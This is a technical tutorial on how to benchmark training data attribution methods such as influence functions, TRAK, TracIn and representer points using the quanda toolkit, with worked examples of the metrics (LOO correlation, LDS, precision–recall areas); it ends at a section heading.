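# How to benchmark training data attribution methods

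## What training data attribution methods compute

Training data attribution (TDA) is the task of estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output of a trained machine learning model. A model's parameters are numbers that training adjusts in many small steps to lower the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. The final parameters don't show which examples caused which adjustments, so attribution methods try to reconstruct this afterward. In *quanda*, a software toolkit for testing attribution methods, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) list debugging, selecting training data and tracing facts among the uses of these methods. The methods use different mathematics, so comparing them first requires knowing what each one calculates.

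### One query and its scores

The *query* is the test example or model output that someone wants to trace to its causes in the training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The training set held about 20,000 patients with 127 features each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left 4 children, 3 of them readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test set.

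They picked one of these misjudged children as the query and computed a score for every training patient. The four children in the training set had scores 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as the next patient's. The one child who had not returned to hospital had a strongly positive score, meaning that extra weight on that child would have lowered the loss on the query. The other three had strongly negative scores. Reading the model's coefficients would not have revealed the cause of the error, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

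Every method discussed here can be written as a function $\tau(z, S)$, in the notation of *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). The function takes a query $z$ and a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and returns $n$ real numbers, one *attribution score* per training example. In the hospital case, a single query yields some 20,000 scores. The definition also needs a choice of which model output the scores are about, such as the loss on the query or the *logit*, the raw value that a classifier computes for a class before turning it into a probability.

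Attribution scores vary more in their names and sign conventions than in their form. Bareeva and colleagues note that the score is called influence, importance, representer value or similarity, depending on the method. A helpful training example is a "proponent" in one paper and "excitatory" in another, but the terms differ slightly in meaning. When a method explains the loss, an example is helpful if it pushes the model towards the correct answer, whereas when a method explains the prediction, an example is excitatory if it pushes the model towards the answer it gave. The two signs are opposite for a misclassified query, which can easily invalidate a comparison between methods.

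### The method families

The formulas use three terms. The *gradient* of the loss on an example lists the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The *Hessian* is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature, or how the gradient changes as the parameters change. A model with $p$ parameters has a gradient with $p$ entries and a Hessian with $p^2$, and much of the work on these methods has tried to avoid constructing the full Hessian. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

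**Influence functions** come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning. The idea is to give one training example $z_i$ slightly more weight in the training loss and work out how the best parameters $\hat\theta$ would shift. To first order the shift is the inverse Hessian times the gradient on $z_i$, with a minus sign. Multiplying it by the gradient on the query gives the change in the query's loss. With the sign arranged so that helpful examples score positive, the result is

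$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Removing an example amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the score divided by $n$ predicts, without retraining, how much the query's loss would rise if we deleted the example and trained again (leave-one-out retraining).

Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients and so tend to get large scores. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points: an example has more influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that little other data constrains. When they left out the inverse Hessian for a classifier separating handwritten 1s from 7s, every training 7 appeared helpful for a query 7 and every 1 appeared harmful. With the full formula, many training 7s also appeared harmful.

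The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so Koh and Liang add a damping term to the Hessian to keep the calculation stable. Forming and inverting the Hessian also requires a lot of computation, on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. EK-FAC, a later method, replaces the exact Hessian with a structured approximation that takes much less computation to invert. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classes EK-FAC with the Hessian-based methods.

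**TRAK** arrives at a similar formula by another road. Park and colleagues first replace the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and for logistic regression statisticians have long had a good estimate of the effect of leaving out an example. These inputs have as many entries as the model has parameters, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that shrinks them to a manageable length while roughly preserving their inner products. Writing $\phi(z)$ for the shrunken gradient of the query and $\Phi$ for the stacked gradients of the training examples, the scores from one model are

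$$\phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top Q,$$

where $Q$ holds, for each training example, one minus the probability that the model gives to its correct label. An example the model already finds obvious therefore counts for little. The matrix in the middle plays the part of the inverse Hessian, and Park and colleagues point out that one can derive the same expression from influence functions with a standard approximation to the curvature.

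TRAK also averages over an *ensemble*, several models trained independently on random subsets of the data, because two runs on the same data can behave differently for reasons that no training example explains. It then sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues choose the cut-off that gives the best result on the linear datamodeling score, a retraining-based metric that they introduce in the same paper and use to evaluate TRAK. This tuning is legitimate, but it puts methods without the step at a disadvantage on that metric.

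**TracIn** scores examples by following the training run rather than analysing the final model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an idealised procedure that trains on one example at a time. After each step, the procedure records how much the loss on the query fell and credits the fall to the example just used. An example's score is the sum of its credits over the run. The scores of all examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over the run, a property few other methods have.

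The idealised version needs the query to be known before training starts, so it is of little practical use. The practical version rests on the fact that, for a small step, the fall in the query's loss is approximately the step size times the inner product of two gradients, one on the training example and one on the query. With $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ and step sizes $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k$, the score becomes

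$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j \, \nabla L(z_i,\theta_j)^\top \, \nabla L(z,\theta_j).$$

The scores are computed without a Hessian. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the gradient approximation and the true change in loss at each step, so the approximation works well at least in that setting. The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. When they used the scores to look for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 30th checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs and the 150th more trucks, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. Near the end of training, the gradients shrink and a checkpoint adds almost nothing to the scores.

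Comparisons often include two simpler variants of TracIn. Grad-Dot uses only the final checkpoint, and Grad-Cos also divides by the lengths of the gradients. SOURCE, a later method that Zhang and colleagues group with TracIn as a path-tracing method, approximates the effect of removing an example by splitting the training run into segments.

**Representer points** work on the last layer only. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network whose training loss includes a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of the last layer's weights. When training has settled, the pull of the data on those weights exactly balances the pull of the penalty, and it follows that the weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' features (the values that enter the last layer). The logits for a query with features $f$ then split into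 one term per training example,

$$\alpha_i \, f_i^\top f, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial(\text{logits of } z_i)}.$$

A term is large only if the training example resembles the query in feature space and has a large weight $\alpha_i$, which happens when the model still fits the example imperfectly. The split is exact for a network trained with the penalty. If the network was trained without it, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to imitate the original, and the split is exact only for this slightly different network. On CIFAR-10, the refit network's outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original's. Garima and colleagues object that the scores may still be unfaithful to the original model, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to influence through the lower layers.

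**Similarity of representations** scores a training example by the inner product or cosine between the network's internal representations of that example and the query, without weighting the result. This requires no gradients or assumptions about how training went. The score still depends on the trained model, which produces the representations.

*BM25* is a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction keeps long documents from ranking higher just because they are long. BM25 doesn't use the language model, so its ranking is the same whether the model is trained or untrained. This makes it a *non-attribution baseline*, a comparison method that doesn't estimate influence. If a method that needs gradients from a large model finds the relevant documents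 no better than BM25 does, its gradients have added nothing on that task.

### Self-influence

An example's *self-influence* is its score when it is also the query. For influence functions, this approximates how much worse the model would do on the example if it had never trained on it. For TracIn, it is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so it is never negative. A wrongly labelled example tends to score high with both methods because nothing else in the data supports its label and the model has to learn it from that one example. Sorting a training set by self-influence is therefore a popular way to look for errors.

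Grad-Cos can do no better than chance at finding wrong labels through self-influence, though it may work well for other queries. It measures the cosine of the angle between two gradients. As Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *dattri*, another software library for attribution, the angle between a gradient and itself is zero, so every training example has a self-influence of exactly 1.

### Removal, contribution and resemblance

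The families of methods compute different quantities. Influence functions and TRAK estimate a *removal effect*, the difference it would make to train without an example. TracIn estimates a *training contribution*, the effect an example had during the actual training run. Similarity methods measure *resemblance*, as do representer points, which also weight each example by how strongly it affects the last layer. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, also distinguishes the first two quantities, noting that earlier methods define influence through changes to the training set, while TracIn keeps the set fixed and tracks how the parameters change during training.

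These can differ widely when the training set contains duplicates. In a simple example, a model has a single parameter $w$, which starts at 0, and the training set consists of two identical examples, A and B. The loss on each is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, so $w=1$ fits both perfectly. The query is identical to A and B. Training alternates between A and B, starting with A, with a step size of one half. The parameter goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75 and on towards 1, and the loss on the query falls from 0.5 towards zero.

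| Quantity | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the query's loss after deleting this copy and retraining | 0 | 0 |
| Influence function at the end of training | 0 | 0 |
| Idealised TracIn | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| TracIn with one checkpoint, at $w=0.5$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Cosine similarity to the query | 1 | 1 |

All of these rows are correct. Deleting one copy doesn't change the loss, because the model learns the same thing from the other, but deleting both would leave the loss at 0.5. Garima and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer their approach, since leave-one-out scores miss the copies' joint influence. Zhang and colleagues add that path tracing avoids giving duplicates identical scores. The idealised version does give them different scores, but A's score is four times B's here only because the model trains on A first. The checkpoint version gives both the same score, which Garima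 and colleagues call an improvement in a sense, because another run would visit the examples in a different order.

Which row is useful depends on the purpose. The removal effect is the right measure for someone who plans to delete a document in the hope that the model will lose a fact, and zero is the correct answer. Someone trying to find where the model learned the fact would want to see both copies, and would consider a method broken if it returned neither.

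A training example's resemblance to the query can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both recognised a photograph as a fish. For a support vector machine that works much like a nearest-neighbour search, the helpful training images were mostly fish that looked like the query. For a deep network with only its top layer retrained, some of the most helpful images were dogs. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) requires the top-scoring training example for a correctly classified query to belong to the same subclass. For example, a frog should not be the explanation for classifying a cat as an animal. This requirement is sensible for explanations meant for human readers, but a method that correctly ranked a dog first for the fish would fail a test based on the same principle.

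Inspecting the top-ranked examples has the same bias. For a query on whether a sentence answers a question about the musical genre of the group Lindisfarne, TRAK's top training example was another question about a musical genre. The match looks convincing, but a search based on word overlap might well have found it too. Park and colleagues, who developed TRAK, call such inspection subjective and unreliable. A single scoring scheme cannot be neutral between the families, because whoever designs it has to decide which of the three quantities counts as correct.

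### Why the papers' own results did not add up

For some years each new method came with its own test, and Bareeva and colleagues observe that results from independent studies are often not directly comparable. The early papers all tested how well a method finds wrong labels, but they set the test up differently. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails and used logistic regression to classify spam. Yeh and colleagues also used logistic regression, but on photographs of cars and horses with 40% of the labels flipped. They reported that representer points found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and that correcting labels in the order ranked by representer points gave better test accuracy. Garima and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class to which an earlier model had assigned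 the highest probability. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the first fifth of the rankings from influence functions and representer points each contained less than half.

These numbers do not show a steady advance, because the experiments differed in the kind of label error (the most plausible wrong class or a random flip) and in how many labels were wrong (40% or 10%). The older methods also ran under different conditions. On CIFAR-10, the Hessian of the whole network took too much computation, so Garima and colleagues computed influence functions on the last layer alone. They did the same for TracIn, which made the comparison fair but limits the result to the last-layer versions of both methods. Representer points had no self-influence to sort by, so these tests used the size of $\alpha_i$ instead.

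Park and colleagues then tested instead how well the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data, and TRAK did much better than TracIn. This does not contradict TracIn's earlier success at finding wrong labels, which is a different task. The ranking also varies when methods are compared on the same models and data. Deng and colleagues ran four of the families this way and found that influence functions did well on a linear classifier, while TRAK led in most of the other settings.

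## The parts of a benchmark: architecture, weights, data and metric

Results from different studies are comparable only if they test methods on the same material, so a benchmark has to specify that material exactly. In quanda, Bareeva and colleagues define a benchmark as the combination of a model architecture, its trained weights, a training set, a set of evaluation queries, and a metric with its settings. They describe this definition as similar to one by Raji, Denton and colleagues (2021), whose position paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* criticises the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress in AI.

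Calling the two definitions "similar" understates their differences. Raji and colleagues define a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric. The datasets must include test data and may include training data. Together, the datasets and metric must represent a task or ability, and a research community must have adopted them as a shared way to compare methods. The quanda definition adds the architecture and weights and requires a training set, but it omits the task and the community.

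The drawback of dropping the task is that a benchmark can have all five of quanda's parts and still lack *construct validity*, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to represent. This is Raji and colleagues' main concern. In quanda's class detection test, for example, a method scores a point whenever its top-ranked training example has the same class as the query. A method that returned any training image from the query's class would get full marks without estimating influence.

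### Why the trained model is part of the benchmark

An ordinary accuracy benchmark consists of test images, correct labels and a rule for counting errors. Each competitor brings a model, and the benchmark compares the models. It doesn't matter how competitors obtained the weights, and they can even keep their training data secret.

An attribution benchmark tests attribution methods, and the model is part of the test material. Which training examples made a network classify a photograph as a fish depends on the specific network. Another network with the same architecture and training data might classify the photograph as a dog, or as a fish because of different examples. The benchmark therefore has to fix the network, and also the training set, because the methods score its examples.

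### What each part fixes

**The architecture** determines which layers and parameters exist, and therefore how much of the model a method uses. Suppose two groups test the last-layer version of TracIn on models that classify the same photographs of 50 kinds of animal. One group uses logistic regression, and the other uses ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers. Logistic regression has only one layer, so TracIn uses the whole model. The last layer of ResNet-50 uses 102,450 parameters to turn 2,048 features into 50 class values. The ResNet-50 that quanda's developers published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has 23.7 million parameters in total, so TracIn would use less than half a percent of them. If TracIn did worse on ResNet-50, the cause could be the layers it left out.

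**The weights** determine which trained copy of the architecture the methods have to explain. Two groups can use the same architecture and training set but end up with different weights, for instance if one trains from random starting weights while the other *fine-tunes*, or continues training, a model that already learned from other data. The fine-tuned model may recognise cats because of photographs in that earlier data, which no method can credit because they aren't in the listed training set. The same problem affects quanda's language-model benchmarks, which use GPT-2 fine-tuned on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GPT-2 had already been trained on a similar collection, so it may have learned a fact before it was fine-tuned on the document that a method is supposed to find.

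**The training set** fixes the candidates that a method ranks, and its composition can also change what a score means. quanda's test for wrong labels ranks the training examples, usually by self-influence, and plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of examples inspected. The score is the area under this curve. A random ranking gets about 0.5. A perfect ranking puts all the wrong labels first, so if a fraction $r$ of the labels are wrong, the curve rises in a straight line to 1 at $r$ and stays there. The area is then

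$$\tfrac{r}{2} + (1-r) = 1 - \tfrac{r}{2}.$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, the best possible score is 0.95, and with 40% wrong it is 0.80. A method that scores 0.80 has therefore made no mistakes on the 40% dataset but many on the 10% dataset.

The order of the training set also matters. According to quanda's *Quickstart*, a method must return a table with one row per query and one column per training example, with the columns in the same order as the dataset. If someone computes the scores on a shuffled copy, the table has the right shape but assigns scores to the wrong examples.

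**The evaluation queries** determine which of the model's outputs the methods must explain. The *Quickstart* example evaluates a method on only 16 queries, which is enough to show that the code works but too few for a comparison. It uses subclass detection, where each query counts as a hit or a miss. For a method with a long-run hit rate of 80%, the standard error with 16 queries is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 16} = 0.1$. Two groups that draw different queries could easily report 11 hits and 14 hits for the same method.

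The rule for choosing queries matters as well as their number. In quanda's mixed-datasets test, the model trains on a large dataset plus a small foreign one, such as photographs plus a few sketches, and every foreign example has the same label. The queries are foreign test images that the model assigns to that label. If they also included foreign images the model got wrong, methods would be scored on tracing those errors to foreign training examples that may not have contributed to them.

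**The metric and its arguments** turn the table of attribution scores into a result. One of quanda's simpler metrics, top-$K$ cardinality, checks whether a method returns different training examples for different queries. It counts the distinct examples across all the top-$K$ lists and divides by the number of queries times $K$. With 1,000 training examples and 200 queries, $K=5$ gives 1,000 places in the lists, so a method could fill them all with different examples and score 1. With $K=10$ there are 2,000 places but only 1,000 examples, so no method can score above 0.5.

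The number of retrained models is another such argument for retraining metrics. Quanda's published configurations for the linear datamodeling score (LDS) use 100 retrained models, according to its *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*. *Evaluation*, a documentation page for the attribution library Bergson, describes comparing scores with hundreds of retraining runs. Both libraries' developers would call the result an LDS, even though the number of retrained models may differ.

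The direction of the scale also varies. Higher scores are better for most of quanda's metrics, but the best score on the model randomisation test is zero. The test correlates a method's scores for the trained model with its scores for a copy with random weights, on the reasoning that the scores should change when the weights do. A method that returned new random numbers each time would also get a nearly perfect score, close to zero. The test is useful only for catching methods that ignore the model, and it makes no sense to average it with the other metrics.

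### The output being attributed

The output that the scores explain isn't one of the five parts and is easy to leave unstated. It is usually the loss, the logit of one class, or the *margin*, which is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a model that gives probability $p$ to the class. TRAK uses the margin for problems with several classes.

A training example can have a large effect on a logit and none on the loss. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits 2, 1 and 0, and removing an example raises them to 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so they don't change, and neither do the loss and the margin. The example would therefore count as important in a benchmark based on logits but irrelevant in one based on the loss.

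The loss and the margin are more closely related. For one query and one checkpoint, with both computed for the same class,

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla(\text{margin}).$$

For any one query, a gradient method therefore ranks the training examples in the same order for the loss and the margin, apart from the reversed sign. The choice between them matters when a metric adds up scores over many queries, as quanda allows when it ranks a whole training set. Each query's loss-based scores include a factor of $1-p$, which the margin-based scores don't have. This factor is 0.5 for a query with $p=0.5$ but only 0.01 for one with $p=0.99$, so the loss-based total mostly reflects queries with low $p$.

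In quanda, the person running the test also chooses whether to explain the true class of a query or the class the model predicted. The *Quickstart* example uses the predicted class. For a misclassified query, this choice can change which training examples score highly, as well as the sign of their scores. If a model classifies a handwritten 4 as a 0, the causes of its output for 0 will probably include training images of zeros, while those of its output for 4 will include other fours.

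### A run in quanda

quanda divides the work among three kinds of software object. An *Explainer* is one attribution method applied to a particular model and training set. Its `explain` function returns the table of scores, and a second function returns self-influences. A *Metric* takes in these tables one batch of queries at a time, through a function called `update`, and works out the result with `compute`. A *Benchmark* holds the model, the data and a Metric, and runs the whole process.

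quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* goes through an example with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and LeNet, a small image network. quanda's developers added a white box of 8 by 8 pixels, always at the same position, to some of the training images of zeros. The network learned to treat the box as a sign of a zero. When it calls a boxed image a zero, a good attribution method should therefore rank the boxed training images above the others.

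The user first calls `load_pretrained` with the benchmark's name, `mnist_shortcut_detection`, to download the altered dataset and the trained network. The user then chooses a method and its settings. The benchmark supplies the model and the training set, so it is hard to test two methods on different models by accident. A call to `evaluate` creates the Explainer, computes the attribution scores for the queries, passes them to the Metric and returns a dictionary whose `"score"` entry holds the result. The tutorial repeats this for five methods: similarity of representations, influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and representer points.

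The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. At each point in a method's ranking, *precision* is the share of examples so far that have the box, and *recall* is the share of all boxed examples found so far. Suppose a method ranks five training images, two of them boxed, and puts the boxed ones first and third. Precision is 1 at the first boxed image and 2/3 at the second. The area, computed in steps, is the average of these two values, about 0.83. For a large training set, a random ranking scores roughly the share of training images that have the box. A score of 0.3 would therefore be very good if 1% of the images had the box, but no better than chance if 30% did.

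Users can start in three ways. They can load a finished benchmark, build one from a trained model and suitable data they already have, or start with a plain dataset and have quanda create the controlled setting, for example by flipping labels, and train a model on it. The functions for all three now have different names than in the 2024 paper, so code copied from the paper needs updating.

| Way to start | Name in 2024 | Current name |
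|---|---|---|
| Use an existing model and data | `assemble` | `from_config` |
| Create a controlled setting and train a model | `generate` | `train` |
| Load a finished benchmark | `download` | `load_pretrained` |

The current versions of the first two read their components from a configuration file. The file can include the optimizer, the number of training epochs and the changes made to the dataset, which makes a benchmark easier to repeat than the five-part definition alone would.

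The collection has also grown, from seven finished benchmarks in an early release from Bareeva and colleagues, all on MNIST, to 33 in the current documentation for quanda. The newer ones add CIFAR-10, the animal photographs in AWA2, and QNLI, a text task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Three more benchmarks cover tracing facts in GPT-2, each with a metric that the 2024 version lacked. Two of these metrics measure how high a method ranks documents that support a fact. The third, tail patch, measures how much one more training step on the retrieved documents raises the probability of the correct answer. quanda can also now run methods from two more attribution libraries, which adds EK-FAC, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos.

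Computing the attribution scores usually takes the most computation, so quanda can save and reuse them for benchmarks that differ only in the metric. The user has to declare that the benchmarks share a model and data. If the declaration is wrong, quanda still reuses the scores and gives incorrect results without warning.

### What the definition leaves open

Two groups can use the same five parts and still run very different tests, because the definition doesn't specify how to run each method. In the MNIST tutorial, TRAK shrinks each gradient to 2,048 numbers. Influence functions use only the last layer, a tenth of the training data for the precomputed part of the calculation, and a projection to 5 dimensions. The tutorial suggests lower settings for a quick trial. These choices are sensible for a demonstration, but a ranking from this run would reflect the settings as well as the methods.

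The definition also doesn't limit how many checkpoints or models a method may use. TracIn benefits from checkpoints saved during training, which are unavailable if only the final weights are published. TRAK is designed to average over several models, but the 2024 version of quanda gave it only one, and Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the quality of its scores. The restriction is still justified if the purpose is to explain one particular model's mistake, because averaging over an ensemble answers a slightly different question, about what models trained on this data typically do. Either rule favours some of the methods, so a benchmark should state whether it tests attribution for one particular model or for models typically trained on the data.

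There is also no limit on compute. On a small dataset, a competitor with enough time could delete each training example in turn, retrain the model, and submit the measured changes as attribution scores. This would score very well on a benchmark of removal effects, but it would be of little use to anyone who wants an attribution method so they can avoid retraining.

Finally, the definition leaves out the retraining seeds, the random choices that make two training runs on the same data differ. They matter most when the ground truth comes from retraining. For each of its finished LDS benchmarks, quanda publishes 101 sets of weights, one for the main model and one for each of the 100 models trained on subsets. Everyone who downloads them checks their method against the same retrained outputs. A group that trains its own 100 models on the same subsets will get a somewhat different ground truth,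 even if the architecture, data and metric are identical.

quanda does record some of this information. When it saves attribution scores, it files them under the benchmark, the method, a code computed from the method's settings, and the size and seed of the query sample. A change to any of these produces a separate file. That is a useful minimum for a published result too, although it doesn't include the computing time.

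### A complete specification

The table below lists every choice for one run of TracIn on the MNIST benchmark. The architecture, weights, training data and metric come from quanda, and the TracIn settings come from its tutorial. The query sample, the output and the limits are examples, because a tester would have to choose them.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Software | quanda, with the exact release number |
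| Architecture | LeNet |
| Weights | The trained network published as `mnist_shortcut_detection` |
| Training set | MNIST digits in the published order, with an 8-by-8 white box on some of the zeros; the benchmark stores the positions of the altered images |
| Evaluation queries | Test images with the same box that the network classifies as 0; a sample of 1,000 (or all, if fewer), drawn with seed 42 |
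| Output attributed | Cross-entropy loss for the predicted class, with the sign set so that examples supporting the prediction score positive |
| Metric | Area under the precision–recall curve for ranking boxed training images above the rest; from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Method and settings | TracIn on the last layer, `fc_3`, with a batch size of 8 |
| Checkpoints and models | All the checkpoints published with the benchmark, with their number stated; one training run, no ensemble |
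| Computing limit | One hour on one named graphics processor, including preparation |
| Retraining seeds | None needed, because the boxes provide the ground truth |
| Comparison | Random scores on the same queries |

To test another method, someone would change only the row for the method and its settings. If they trained a new LeNet instead of downloading the published one, the weights would differ and the result would belong to a different benchmark. The LDS version would also need an entry for the file that lists the 100 training subsets and another for the 100 retrained models or the seeds used to train them.

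## Ground truth by retraining on subsets of the data

An attribution score can be read as a prediction of how a model's output would change if the model were trained on different data. To check the prediction, we can change the training set, retrain the model and compare the new output with the old one.

### Leaving out one example

The smallest change is to delete a single example. Write $f(z;S)$ for the output on query $z$ of a model trained on the set $S$. The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of example $z_i$ is

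$$f(z;\,S\setminus\{z_i\}) - f(z;\,S).$$

Some models are simple enough to retrain by hand. Suppose the training set is the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model has a single parameter, which it outputs for every query. Training picks the value that minimizes the average squared distance to the numbers. That value is their mean, so the model outputs 3. After retraining without the 6, it outputs 2, so the LOO effect of the 6 is −1.

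The influence function gives a slightly different number. If the loss is half the squared distance, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient on the 6 is $3-6=-3$. Multiplying by the example's weight of 1/4 gives a predicted change of −0.75. This estimate is too small in magnitude because it divides by four, while the retrained model averages only three numbers.

| Deleted number | Output after retraining | LOO effect | Influence estimate |
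|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

Deng and colleagues define the *LOO correlation* for their library as the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured changes. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Here every estimate is three quarters of the true effect, so the LOO correlation is 1 even though three of the four estimates are wrong. The underestimate hardly matters in practice, because with 50,000 examples each estimate would be 49,999/50,000 of the true effect.

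Measuring every LOO effect for CIFAR-10 would require retraining 50,000 networks, one for each training example, and several times that many to average out the differences between runs on the same data. Testers therefore measure the effects of only a sample of examples, deleting one at a time. Each deletion also changes a large model very little.

LOO results on neural networks have also been consistently poor. In the summary by Deng and colleagues, all nine methods beat random scores on LOO correlation for a linear classifier, but none did for neural networks. On the same networks, six of the nine beat random scores on the linear datamodeling score, TRAK by a wide margin. Because every method fails the LOO test on these networks, the test can't rank the methods, and the failures could be due to either the methods or the test.

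### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) replaces many tiny deletions with fewer, much larger ones. The idea comes from *Datamodels*, in which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) treated training and testing a network as a function of which examples were in the training set. They trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, at about 17 seconds each on one graphics processor. For each query, they then fitted a linear regression to predict a network's output on that query from 50,000 zeros and ones marking which examples were in its training subset.

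The fitted regression is a *datamodel*, and its weights are attribution scores, one per training example. On new subsets, its predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output of 100 networks trained on each subset. This correlation was computed over all the queries together, so it is partly due to some images being easier than others. The relationship also held for the individual images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted.

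Park and colleagues turned this procedure into a test that works for any attribution method. Instead of fitting the weights, the tester takes the method's own scores and checks how well they predict the retrained outputs:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each with a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ examples. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets with $\alpha=0.5$.
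2. Train on each subset and record the output for the query. They trained five models per subset and averaged the outputs.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its members.
4. Rank the subsets by these sums and again by the retrained outputs, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat for other queries and average the results. They used 2,000 queries per dataset.

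For one query the score is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\Big(\{f(z;S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}\tau(z,S)_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. A score of 1 means that the sums put the subsets in exactly the right order. Random scores average 0, and a perfect method with its signs reversed gets −1.

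The design above takes 500 training runs, but the same models can be reused for every query and every method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the LDS as a standard evaluation practice that is still limited to small scales by the compute it needs. The paper also derives corrections for the noise that remains after averaging a few runs.

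Datamodels do very well on this test because the regression fits its weights to the same kind of data that the test uses. Park and colleagues call them an "oracle" for that reason, and present TRAK as a way to approach the LDS of datamodels with far fewer trained models.

### The four numbers again

The set 1, 2, 3, 6 has six subsets of two numbers, so we can compute the LDS for $\alpha=0.5$ exactly. An attribution score should be positive if the example raises the output, so the influence scores are the first table's estimates with the signs reversed: −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.75. The last column of the next table shows the results of a cruder method, which gives the 6 a score of 1 and the other numbers a score of 0.

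| Subset | Output after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum when only the 6 gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 2.0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 6 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2, 6 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3, 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The influence scores put the six subsets in the right order, so their LDS is 1, even though they get the size of the differences wrong. From the lowest subset to the highest, the sums rise by 1.5 and the outputs by 3. The LDS ignores scale, so multiplying every score by 100 would leave it unchanged.

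The LDS also doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. All the subsets have the same size, so adding 1 to each of the four scores raises every sum by 2 and leaves their order, and therefore the LDS of 1, unchanged. But the new scores of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.75 would imply that even the data point 1 pulls the mean up. The LDS therefore can't confirm that examples with positive scores help and those with negative scores harm, only that one example contributes more than another.

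The crude method ties three subsets at the bottom and three at the top. Tied subsets share the average of their ranks, which gives 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 against the true 1 to 6, and the correlation is $13.5/\sqrt{17.5\times13.5}\approx 0.88$. (Its LOO correlation is even higher, about 0.93.) The method doesn't distinguish the 1, the 2 and the 3, yet its correlation is only 0.12 below perfect, because large effects dominate the ranking of subsets. In a big dataset, the variance that one example adds to the sums grows with the square of its score, so an example with a tenth of the largest score adds a hundredth as much variance. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method orders the moderately important examples correctly.

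Real scores vary a lot. On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 models scored about 0.36 in one of the configurations that Park and colleagues report. They also compared TRAK's attribution scores with those of the datamodels, among the training examples to which the datamodels give any weight. The rank correlation was only 0.26, and TracIn's was 0.00, so even TRAK divides credit among individual examples very differently from the datamodels. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run.

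### Deleting the top of the ranking

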